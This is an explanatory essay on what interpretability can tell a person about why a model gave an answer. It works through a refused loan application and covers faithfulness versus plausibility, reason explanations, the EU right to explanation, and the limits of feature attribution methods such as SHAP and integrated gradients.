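# Explaining a model's answer in words: what interpretability can and cannot supply

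## What is there to explain when a model gives an answer?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain models in terms a person can understand. Today it mainly deals with neural networks. A neural network is a long arithmetical procedure whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. Programmers write the procedure, and training then adjusts the parameters over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. Anyone who has the file of parameters can read every one of them, but cannot tell from them why the network gave a particular answer to a particular question.

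People have different reasons for asking why a model gave an answer. A developer may be looking for a fault, a regulator may suspect discrimination, and a customer may want to know what went wrong with her application. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers were using "interpretability" for several distinct ideas, and Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, still found no agreed definition. Following a single answer through a model makes it easier to see what needs explaining.

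### From a page of text to one word

Suppose a lender has a language model read loan applications. The model receives a page of text with the applicant's income, debts, payment record and address, then an instruction to approve or refuse, then the word "Decision:". The model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. This computation is called the forward pass. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is a useful source for actual sizes because OpenAI released the parameters of both models to the public.

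The first step splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 entries. Each entry has its own vector, a row of 2,880 numbers in a table, and the network replaces each token with its vector. The table is part of the parameters, so a given token starts out as the same 2,880 numbers in every application.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from elsewhere in the text. In the standard design it has several "heads", and each head works out, for the vector at "Decision:", how strongly to weight every position up to that point. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix of parameters and adds them up in the proportions it has found. In this way something about the applicant's debts, forty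 lines earlier, can reach the place where the answer will appear. The feed-forward block handles each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, puts each resulting number through a fixed curve, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both blocks add their result to the vector that was already there. If x is the vector at one position, and one leaves out some rescaling, a layer does this:

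x becomes x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

x becomes x + feedforward(x)

Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes an application. They differ from one application to the next, while the parameters stay the same.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score z for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by setting the probability of entry w to exp(z_w) divided by the sum of exp(z_v) over all entries v. Suppose "refuse" gets 0.93, "approve" gets 0.06, and the other 201,086 entries share the remaining 0.01. A program draws a token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and then the forward pass runs again for the next token. If the model writes a paragraph of reasons before or after its decision, it generates every token of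 that paragraph in the same way.

### Why the numbers are not yet an explanation

Someone who has the parameters can see every part of this process, but there is a lot of it. An application of 300 tokens produces about 62 million activations in gpt-oss-120b, even counting only the vector after each block. The model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion for any one token, because each layer has 128 alternative feed-forward blocks and uses four of them for each token. The larger of the two newer models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion per token.

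Lipton proposed a strict test under which a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A person doing one multiplication per second, without sleep, would need more than 160 years to calculate a single token of gpt-oss-120b's output.

But size is only part of the problem. Lipton pointed out that a long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree, fails the same test. Yet each step in a decision tree still has a plain description, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Activations come without descriptions, and the network's behaviour does not determine which number should carry which meaning. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a very small network that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. If we rotate the intermediate result by any rotation O and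 undo the rotation before the second step, the network computes xW₁OO⁻¹W₂, which equals xW₁W₂. This changes the intermediate numbers but none of the outputs, so someone who had found "debt" in the seventeenth number of the first version would find something else there in the second. The fixed curve in a feed-forward block prevents such a rotation of the numbers that come straight out of it, which makes those numbers more likely to mean something individually but does not guarantee that they do.

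Even a correct label for what a model's activations represent does not show that the model uses that information. If a researcher can work out the applicant's sex from the activations, this does not by itself show that the model discriminates. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) distinguishes between the information a model encodes and the information it uses. For example, a translation model may encode the grammatical structure of a sentence but translate without drawing on it. To establish that a model uses some information, a researcher has to show that the information made a difference to the output.

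Courts have also had to decide what counts as an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and she asked for the logic behind it. EU data protection law entitles her to "meaningful information" about that logic. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand and contest the decision.

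### Three questions about a refused loan

The applicant whose loan the model refused will probably ask, "Why did you refuse me?" That question combines at least three: what caused the refusal, what change would have reversed it, and whether it was justified. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) reach much the same division by asking why people need explanations. They answer that people need them to understand why a decision was made, to contest it, and to learn what they could change to get a different one.

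A toy example, with a program in place of the network, shows how much the answers can differ. The program makes two checks. The first refuses anyone whose postcode is on a list. The second runs only if the postcode passes, and refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past year. Our applicant has a listed postcode and a missed payment.

The postcode caused the refusal, because the program stopped at the first check and never reached her payments. Yet changing the postcode alone would not have helped, since she would then have failed the second check; she also needed a clean record. A true answer to the first question, given alone, would therefore mislead her about what to fix. It also would not show whether the lender was right. The list might come from flood maps, which matter for a mortgage, or it might trace the districts where an ethnic minority lives, and the program runs identically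 in both cases. To judge the refusal, we need facts about the list, the law and the purpose of lending. Philosophers call these normative reasons, as opposed to the considerations on which somebody in fact acted.

A counterfactual explanation is a fairly standard way to say what would have reversed a decision. Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement that the model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those values had been different and all else the same. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. One can check such a statement by running the model again on an altered application, without looking inside the model. The Court of Justice thought that information of this kind might well be enough for the Austrian customer. One decision usually has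 several true counterfactuals, though, and the smallest change is not always the helpful one, since it may involve something the applicant cannot change, such as her age.

A counterfactual can also be accurate when a model decides on absurd grounds. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts people more for being Capricorns. If the lender's model favored Capricorns too, moving the applicant's birthday by a few weeks would get her the loan, and it would be correct to tell her so. In Lipton's more realistic case from credit scoring, a borrower improves her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending exactly as before. This can raise her score and get her a better decision without making her any more able to repay.

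A medical case that Lipton reports from earlier work by Caruana and colleagues shows that the first and third questions can have different answers. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because asthma patients received more aggressive treatment and so fewer of them died. An explanation that traced a patient's low score to her asthma would be correct about the cause. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could wait would withhold the treatment that had lowered the risk for patients like her.

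### Explanations after the fact

There are two broad ways to explain a machine-learning model. One is to build a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree. The other, called post-hoc explanation, is to explain a trained model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. "Post-hoc" refers only to when the explanation is produced, not to what it is based on. Some post-hoc methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, while others examine its activations in detail.

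According to Madsen and colleagues, industry mostly relies on post-hoc explanations, including for loan assessment, because firms seldom have the expertise to build readable models of their own and prefer off-the-shelf general-purpose ones. Even a model designed to be readable may not be. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. They cite attention weights, which researchers first took for a built-in explanation and later doubted.

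The most important distinction for judging these explanations is between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a reader. The distinction predates Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, which argues that many researchers blur it and that doing so is dangerous. In the example of the program with two checks, imagine that the postcode list came from a botched data import and contains every postcode ending in 7. The lender could write to the applicant, "Your repayments would have taken up too large a share of your income." Most readers would accept this explanation, but it is entirely unfaithful because the program never looked at her income. The lender could instead write, "We refused you because your postcode ends in 7." That explanation is faithful, but the applicant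 would take it for a misprint.

The first of the two letters is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst case. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments, some on credit prediction, in which a model relied on race or gender and an unfaithful explanation could hide this from users. Something similar may have happened in the Austrian case. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and the Vienna court that referred the case objected that this information made her look creditworthy when the actual profile showed the opposite.

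Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that asking people whether an explanation is good cannot establish that it is faithful. People who do not already understand the model can only report whether they find the explanation convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg also think we will probably never find a perfectly faithful explanation, because an explanation people can follow is an approximation, and for some inputs what it leaves out will matter. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input. This seems right, but they raise a difficulty that they do not resolve. Faithfulness is a match with the model's "reasoning process", and nobody has settled what that process is. It is obvious in the toy program, because a person wrote the two checks, but in a network with 116.8 billion parameters somebody has to decide what counts as a check before anyone can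 identify one.

Researchers have tried five main kinds of explanation on answers like the refused loan:

- A feature attribution gives each part of the application, such as the stated income or the address, a number for its contribution to the refusal.
- A self-explanation is text from the model itself that gives reasons for the refusal, whether the model writes it afterwards or as a chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer.
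- A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out one identifiable computation, for instance a comparison of debts with income.
- Parameter components are simple pieces into which researchers split the parameters themselves, in such a way that any one application needs only a few of them.
- A verbalizer is a second language model that has learned to describe the first one's activations in words.

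## What would a person accept as a model's reasoning?

People are used to explaining themselves to each other, and they have fairly settled expectations of what they will hear. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2019) reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had learned about these expectations. He thought that researchers who built explanation methods mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

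Explanations are contrastive in that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, usually without naming the alternative. The applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" probably means "rather than approve me", and a missed payment may be the answer. But she may be thinking of her brother, who has the same income and got his loan last month. Then the missed payment answers her question only if he never missed one. Or she may wonder why the lender didn't offer her a smaller loan. Nothing in her application explains that, because the lender's instruction allowed only "approve" or "refuse".

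Explanations are selective because a full list of causes would be useless. Every line of the application may shift the probability of "refuse" a little, and the examples the network was trained on also affected it. People name one or two causes, and Miller found that they tend to choose something unusual or something somebody could have done differently. They would probably name a missed payment, which is both, rather than a steady salary, which is neither, even if the salary mattered just as much to the calculation.

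An explanation is also part of a conversation, and a good explainer fits it to what the other person already knows. If the applicant remembers the missed payment but believes the bank has deleted the record, she needs to hear that the record is still there. In an example from *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023), engineers who ask about a car theft may want to know how the glass broke, while a friend of the thief wants to know why he did it. Miller also found that causes help people more than probabilities do, so the applicant would learn little from hearing that "refuse" had a probability of 0.93.

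An explanation can meet Miller's criteria and still be false. The lender's invented letter about the size of the repayments gives a single cause, contrasts the applicant's case with one the lender would have approved, and suits a reader who knows nothing about the program. The criteria describe what people will accept, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. They still matter for faithful explanations, because somebody has to choose which contrast to draw and which causes to leave out, and the forward pass doesn't determine either choice.

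### Two meanings of "reason"

The thief's friend wants a reason, and philosophers use that word for two things. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against a decision, whoever makes it and whatever caused it. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acted on, as they saw it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who eats spinach because he believes it is a good source of iron. The iron is his motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason, because spinach is not in fact a good source of iron.

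When a human loan officer makes the decision, his motivating reason can differ from the normative reasons for it. Suppose he refuses the applicant because of a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name. The missed payment is his motivating reason, but it doesn't support the refusal. Now suppose he refuses her because he dislikes her accent, while her debts are far too high for another loan. Her debts are a good normative reason to refuse her, but they played no part in his decision.

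Motivating reasons therefore concern what caused the answer, and normative reasons concern what would justify it. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) say that people affected by a decision ask both how it came about and why it is right, and that describing the process does not answer the second question. Taylor points out that an applicant who wants to judge whether a refusal was fair also needs to know how the lender treats other people, since requiring a higher salary from one applicant than from another for the same loan would be unfair even if each received a correct explanation of her own result.

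### Can a model have reasons?

Baum and colleagues think explainable AI should provide motivating reasons. Their argument starts from responsibility. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager who makes the final decision on job applicants with the help of a ranking system. He has put an applicant called April among his top three because of her work experience, grades, foreign language and time spent abroad. The system leaves her out. It may be biased against Black women like April, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, which Herbert missed. He cannot tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary.

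This matters because a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but not whether he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can properly blame him for discrimination if he follows the system. Since he had good grounds to trust an accredited system, there may be nobody to blame.

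Baum and colleagues argue that even if Herbert and the system usually agree, the system can improve his decisions only when it disagrees with him. They concede that Herbert could sometimes side with whichever of the two has been right more often. But a track record is hard to establish in hiring, where nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

On this account, Herbert needs a list of the considerations the system relied on, with their weights and the part each one played. A single consideration can play more than one part. In one version of the story, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. Because of the bribe, the system no longer counts her degree as a reason to hire her, and it also counts the bribe itself as a reason against hiring her. Herbert agrees about the degree, but he is unscrupulous and thinks a rich, well-connected family would be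 good for the company. A counterfactual explanation would correctly tell him that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, but it would not separate the bribe's effect on the value of her degree, which he accepts, from its use as a reason against her.

A ranking system can have motivating reasons in what Baum and colleagues call a functional sense. Information in the input is a motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. They say that a system reasons if it reliably moves from certain premises to certain conclusions.

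They acknowledge that a neural network may contain no decision process of the relevant kind, or that the process may be inaccessible or too complicated for anyone to understand. If there is none, they would still accept an explanation that somebody constructs from the outside by interpreting how the system behaves, for example by building a simpler model that gives roughly the same recommendations for similar applicants. But they also say that a reason explanation must refer to the information that actually contributed to the recommendation, and not to confabulations, meaning fluent claims that are not based on what they purport to describe. A simpler model can agree with the original on every nearby applicant and still rely on different information.

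In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) replies to Baum and colleagues and to the philosopher John Zerilli, who defends a similar view. Graff divides philosophical theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither covers explainable AI methods.

On causal or dispositional accounts, someone acts for a reason when the right sort of state, such as a belief together with a desire, causes the action or disposes the person towards it. Models have internal states that cause outputs. But to have a motivating reason, an agent must also take the consideration to count in favour of the action. Graff holds that it is unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could amount to that attitude. In the loan case, a researcher might show that the words "one missed payment" raised the score for "refuse", but this would not show that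 anything in the network treats a missed payment as a good ground for refusing.

In interpretative theories, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing what seemed good about it to the decider, not by identifying a special inner cause. Graff draws two conditions from this. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision seemed good to the decider, and the decider must have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise. For example, a loan officer who cites a missed payment can add that he worries about default and would overlook a payment missed during a hospital stay. Graff finds that black-box models and the methods for explaining them meet neither condition. He prefers to call what these methods produce causal explanations, because talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the system too heavily.

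This disagreement is partly about a word, since Baum and colleagues openly give up the inner attitude that Graff's argument about causes requires. But the choice of word affects what people infer. An applicant who hears that "the model's reason was your missed payment" will probably assume that it would have affected the decision if the bank had caused the missed payment by mistake. The functional definition does not justify that assumption, which someone would have to test by changing the application and checking whether the model's decision changes.

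Language models also pose some difficulty for the interpretative half of Graff's argument, which he directs at models that classify. A language model will answer any number of follow-up questions about why a missed payment matters, usually in a way a loan officer would find sensible. Against such a model, the argument has to rest on accuracy, which experiments can at least test, and on whether the concerns in the text have anything to do with how the model computes its decisions.

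### Giving up on motivating reasons

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree with Baum and colleagues about what an explanation should contain and with Graff that current methods do not supply it. In their example, a black-box model rejects Steve's loan application. An explanation method then builds a simple model that would also have rejected it, and identifies which of his figures weighed most in the simple model. Another applicant would get a simple model with different weights. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalization, and Babic and Cohen had earlier called such methods "fool's gold". At most, the explanation gives Steve normative reasons, meaning considerations that could support a rejection, when he had asked what led to this one.

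They propose asking whether a model's decisions are justifiable instead of asking for explanations. An appeals court in the United States, they note, checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what truly moved the judge. We also take paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because we trust the trials and the agencies behind it. And an explanation can be clear without helping. If an algorithm allocated donor organs by accepted criteria but marked down anyone who drove a red sports car, knowing this would reduce our trust in it. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, an article in Internet Policy Review, makes a similar argument about the law and denies that a justification has to come from the decider's motives.

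They are surely right that a lender has to defend its results as well as describe its machinery. But replacing explanation with justifiability leaves a gap where the applicant may have most reason to worry. Suppose her debts would justify a refusal, but the model refused her because her postcode indicated her ethnicity. A review that checks only whether good reasons for the refusal exist will pass it. A statistical audit might show that the lender refuses too many people from certain districts, but not whether her postcode caused her refusal. The comparison with the appeals court is also less reassuring than it looks, because the court reviews reasons that a judge has signed, and nobody has signed reasons for the model's decision.

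### Are people any easier to read?

An obvious retort to Graff and to Babic and colleagues is that human deciders may not know their own reasons either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. They wrote that people who make important decisions often go by hunches and are frequently wrong about their real motives, and that we fail to notice this because people are good at inventing rationalizations afterwards. Since we still accept a few sentences of practical reasons from a judge or a loan officer, they concluded that we should accept the same sort of thing from an algorithm. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument. He also quotes a later version in which Zerilli suggests testing whether explanations of an algorithm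 let us predict its outputs at least as accurately as people's explanations let us predict their decisions.

Many lawyers assume that people can explain their own reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), quoted in the Internet Policy Review article, hold that people "are not 'black boxes'" about their motivating reasons, since we commonly ask for these reasons and accept the answers.

The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually all of them said no. Nisbett and Wilson also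 compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. The two were much alike, and Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people often work out their reasons as an outsider would, from common ideas about what would plausibly cause such behaviour.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those who later said they had suspected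 something. The rest of the time they gave reasons, some of which mentioned details that only the rejected face had. Participants were about as detailed, emotional and certain in these reports as in their reports on real choices.

These results show that a person's sincere and fluent explanation can be a confabulation, and that neither the speaker nor the listener may be able to tell. They do not show that this is always the case, since the choices were quick and inconsequential, and the experimenters had deliberately hidden the relevant factor. A loan officer who checks a written policy and finds that the applicant fails its fourth condition is much better placed to say why he refused her. Peters similarly objects to the inference Zerilli and colleagues draw from the claim that people are frequently mistaken about their motives, which is that human decisions are no more transparent than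 algorithmic ones.

Peters's main reply is that giving a reason can affect how the speaker decides afterwards. Peters draws on the view that a statement such as "I refused her because of the missed payment" commits the speaker to acting in line with it, whereas philosophers usually treat it as a report on something already in the speaker's mind and ask whether it is accurate. The officer will try to act as his statement implies, because he wants to be consistent and because other people will hold him to it. If the next applicant also has a missed payment, he will feel some pressure to refuse her too, or to explain what is different. So even if his statement was partly made up, it can become a fairly good guide to his later decisions. This fits well with later work by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), in which participants who had accepted a swapped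 photograph as their own choice were afterwards more inclined to prefer that face.

According to Peters, the systems that explain AI decisions do nothing of this kind, but their explanations look like human reasons and so may lead people to expect it. He claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than algorithms. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, find the same difference in the law. Legal systems require officials to give reasons partly because officials decide more carefully when they know they will have to explain their decisions. Requiring explanations from a model does not have this effect. They argue that a model's explanations can still make people trust the system, which they consider a danger when the other benefits of giving reasons are missing.

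A language model that processes one application at a time, as in the lender's case, could not meet Peters's condition. Whatever it writes about the first applicant does not change its parameters or appear in the text of the second application, so it cannot affect the second decision. Within a single text, what the model writes can affect what follows, because every token it generates becomes part of the input for the next one. If the model has written that a missed payment led to the refusal, and the applicant answers that the bank's mistake caused the missed payment, the earlier sentence can influence what the model writes next. Engineers could extend this influence to later decisions by adding past explanations to each new application, or by training the model to decide in line with the reasons it has given.

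Whether that would be enough depends on why one wants the condition. If the aim is to predict later decisions from the stated reason, it doesn't matter whether self-respect or training produces the consistency, and researchers can measure it. Peters also expects the speaker to hold herself to what she has said. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, takes a similar standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom giving a reason means taking on commitments that one may later have to repair or withdraw. It is hard to see what a model would lose by breaking a commitment, but the lender has plenty to lose. The lender could make the commitment itself by publishing the reason and checking later decisions against it.

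### What the law requires

European law already puts the duty to explain on the firm. In the credit case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Vienna court had asked an expert what the firm should give the customer. He wanted her to have the personal data behind her score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data counted as the same. He also wanted her to have a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

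The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. It agreed that the customer had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result in her case, but it decided what the explanation must contain by looking at what she needs it for. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles her to give her point of view and contest the decision, and she cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore rejected both a bare formula and a list of every step, and required the firm to explain what it "actually applied" in a way that lets her tell which of her personal data it used. The firm cannot excuse itself by saying that the operations are too complex.

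The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The Court held that if the profile behind the refusal did differ from the favourable picture Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer, the firm must explain how it arrived at that profile. The Court also made it harder for firms to withhold information as a trade secret. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A national law that rules out access in advance is incompatible with the GDPR.

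This demand is in some tension with the Court's view that a counterfactual might be enough. As the toy program showed, a counterfactual can be correct without revealing which check the program applied, so a customer who wants to know whether the firm relied on her address may need more. The judgment also gives her no right to a good reason. A lender that favours Capricorns could comply by saying so clearly, and she would then have to contest the decision on other grounds. If nobody can describe the procedure, which may well be the case with a large language model, a literal reading of the judgment leaves the firm unable to meet its duty, and the Court did not say what the firm should do.

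The GDPR rule covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help an applicant whose file went to a loan officer along with the model's recommendation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover cases like hers. If a decision significantly affects someone and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision and the part a high-risk AI system played in it. The lender must provide the explanation because it is the one using the system. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

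The starting date of this right is unclear. The 2026 amendments moved the obligations for systems in Annex III, the list that includes credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed rules are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its own it would fall under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is among the postponed rules. The safer reading is that the applicant cannot count on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, although a lawyer could argue that it already applies because it refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III. The GDPR right that the Austrian customer relied on is in force now.

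## Can feature attributions say why a model chose its answer?

Feature attributions are a natural first choice for a lender that owes an applicant an explanation, because they work on existing models and give a short result, one number for each part of the application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) report in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that doctors and medical researchers also use them, for intensive care alerts, cancer prognosis and choosing patients for clinical trials. The numbers have exact definitions, but knowing what to conclude from them is much harder.

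### Dividing a refusal among the facts

The best-known attributions come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered how players who earn something together should divide it. If the players join one at a time, each can be credited with the amount the total rises when she joins. That amount depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining.

To apply this to a model, treat the facts in an application as the players and the model's output as the total. Let v(S) be the output when the model has only the facts in the set S. If there are n facts, the Shapley value of fact i is

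φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i. The second is the difference fact i makes to the output when it joins those facts. The values always add up to the difference between the output with all the facts and the output with none. A fact that never changes the output gets zero, and two interchangeable facts get the same value.

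Most models cannot run if the income is left blank, so a missing value has to be replaced with something. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually takes replacement values from other people's applications, runs the model on each combination and averages the results. Someone has to use their judgement to choose these other applications, which are called the baseline. An applicant with a middling income may get a large score for it against a baseline of very rich people and almost none against a baseline of people with incomes like hers.

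The number of sets doubles with each additional fact, and 20 facts give more than a million, so SHAP works from a sample. One common version draws sets at random, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one coefficient per fact. The fit gives most weight to very small and very large sets. With the right weights, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every set were included, and a sample gives an approximation. Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 sets and 100 baseline examples in their experiments on tables of data.

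LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), also fits a linear formula, but only to the model's behaviour near one application. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on them, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. The user decides how quickly the weight falls off with distance.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), needs access to the inside of the model. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes very slightly. The method starts from a baseline input b, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

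attribution of i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

A program replaces the integral with a sum over a few steps along the line. As with Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between the outputs for the application and the baseline.

### Three rules with the same attribution

Suppose a model uses only two facts, low income and short employment, each coded 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline is someone with neither problem, (0,0), and our applicant has both, (1,1). The output is the probability of a refusal. Here are three models the lender might have:

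| Rule | Neither fact | Low income only | Short employment only | Both facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Both": refuse if both facts hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Either": refuse if at least one holds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Half each": each fact adds one half | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

All three are certain to refuse her. Two facts can join in only two orders, so the Shapley value of low income is half the difference it makes when it joins first, plus half the difference it makes when it joins second:

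- "Both": ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½
- "Either": ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½
- "Half each": ½ × (½ − 0) + ½ × (1 − ½) = ½

Each rule treats the two facts alike, so short employment also gets ½ every time. But the applicant needs different advice under each rule. Under the "both" rule, she needs to solve only one of the problems, for example by staying in her job longer. Under the "either" rule, a raise would not help unless she also had a longer employment record. Under the "half each" rule, solving one problem would cut her chance of refusal from 100% to 50%. An adviser who sees only the two attributions cannot tell which advice to give.

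The attribution also doesn't show whether one fact alone was enough for a refusal. Either fact was enough under the "either" rule, but not under the "both" rule. The outputs that go into the calculation contain this information, but the averaging discards it. One more number would recover it here: the output with both facts, minus the outputs with each fact alone, plus the output with neither. This is 1 for "both", −1 for "either" and 0 for "half each". With 20 facts, however, there are 190 pairs to check, as well as the triples.

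LIME's coefficients depend on how its user sets the weights. If all four possible applicants get equal weight, the coefficients are ½ and ½ under every rule, just like the Shapley values. If the applicant with neither problem gets almost no weight, because she differs most from ours, the coefficients approach 1 and 1 for "both", 0 and 0 for "either", and ½ and ½ for "half each". These numbers correctly give the effect of changing one fact alone. But under the "either" rule, an applicant who saw two zeros might well conclude that neither her income nor her employment had anything to do with the refusal.

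### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) proved a general result about this kind of ambiguity that applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

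The reason for the result is easiest to see in a model that uses only income. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the applicant's output minus the average output. We can make the output rise or fall with income near her present income, then choose the outputs at distant incomes to produce any average we want. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even though a slightly higher income would raise her output in one and lower it in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend the argument to models with many features.

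The theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution. Suppose a user sees an attribution and has to guess whether the model's output rises or falls with income. Her worst-case accuracy on rising models and her worst-case accuracy on falling models add up to at most one, so she could do as well by tossing a coin. The same limit holds if she wants to know whether the model responds to income at all.

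The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about. It also requires a family of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with suitable straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Our two yes-or-no facts can't vary continuously, so the three rules illustrate the problem but are not a case of the theorem.

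The theorem still leaves some ways to learn how a feature affects the model's answer. If the model is linear, the attributions give the right answer. For a small enough change, the plain gradient at the application is reliable where SHAP and integrated gradients are not. Anyone who can run the model can alter the feature and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, and a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. About 20,000 runs would give a more than 90% chance of detecting a model that responds to the watermark, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together.

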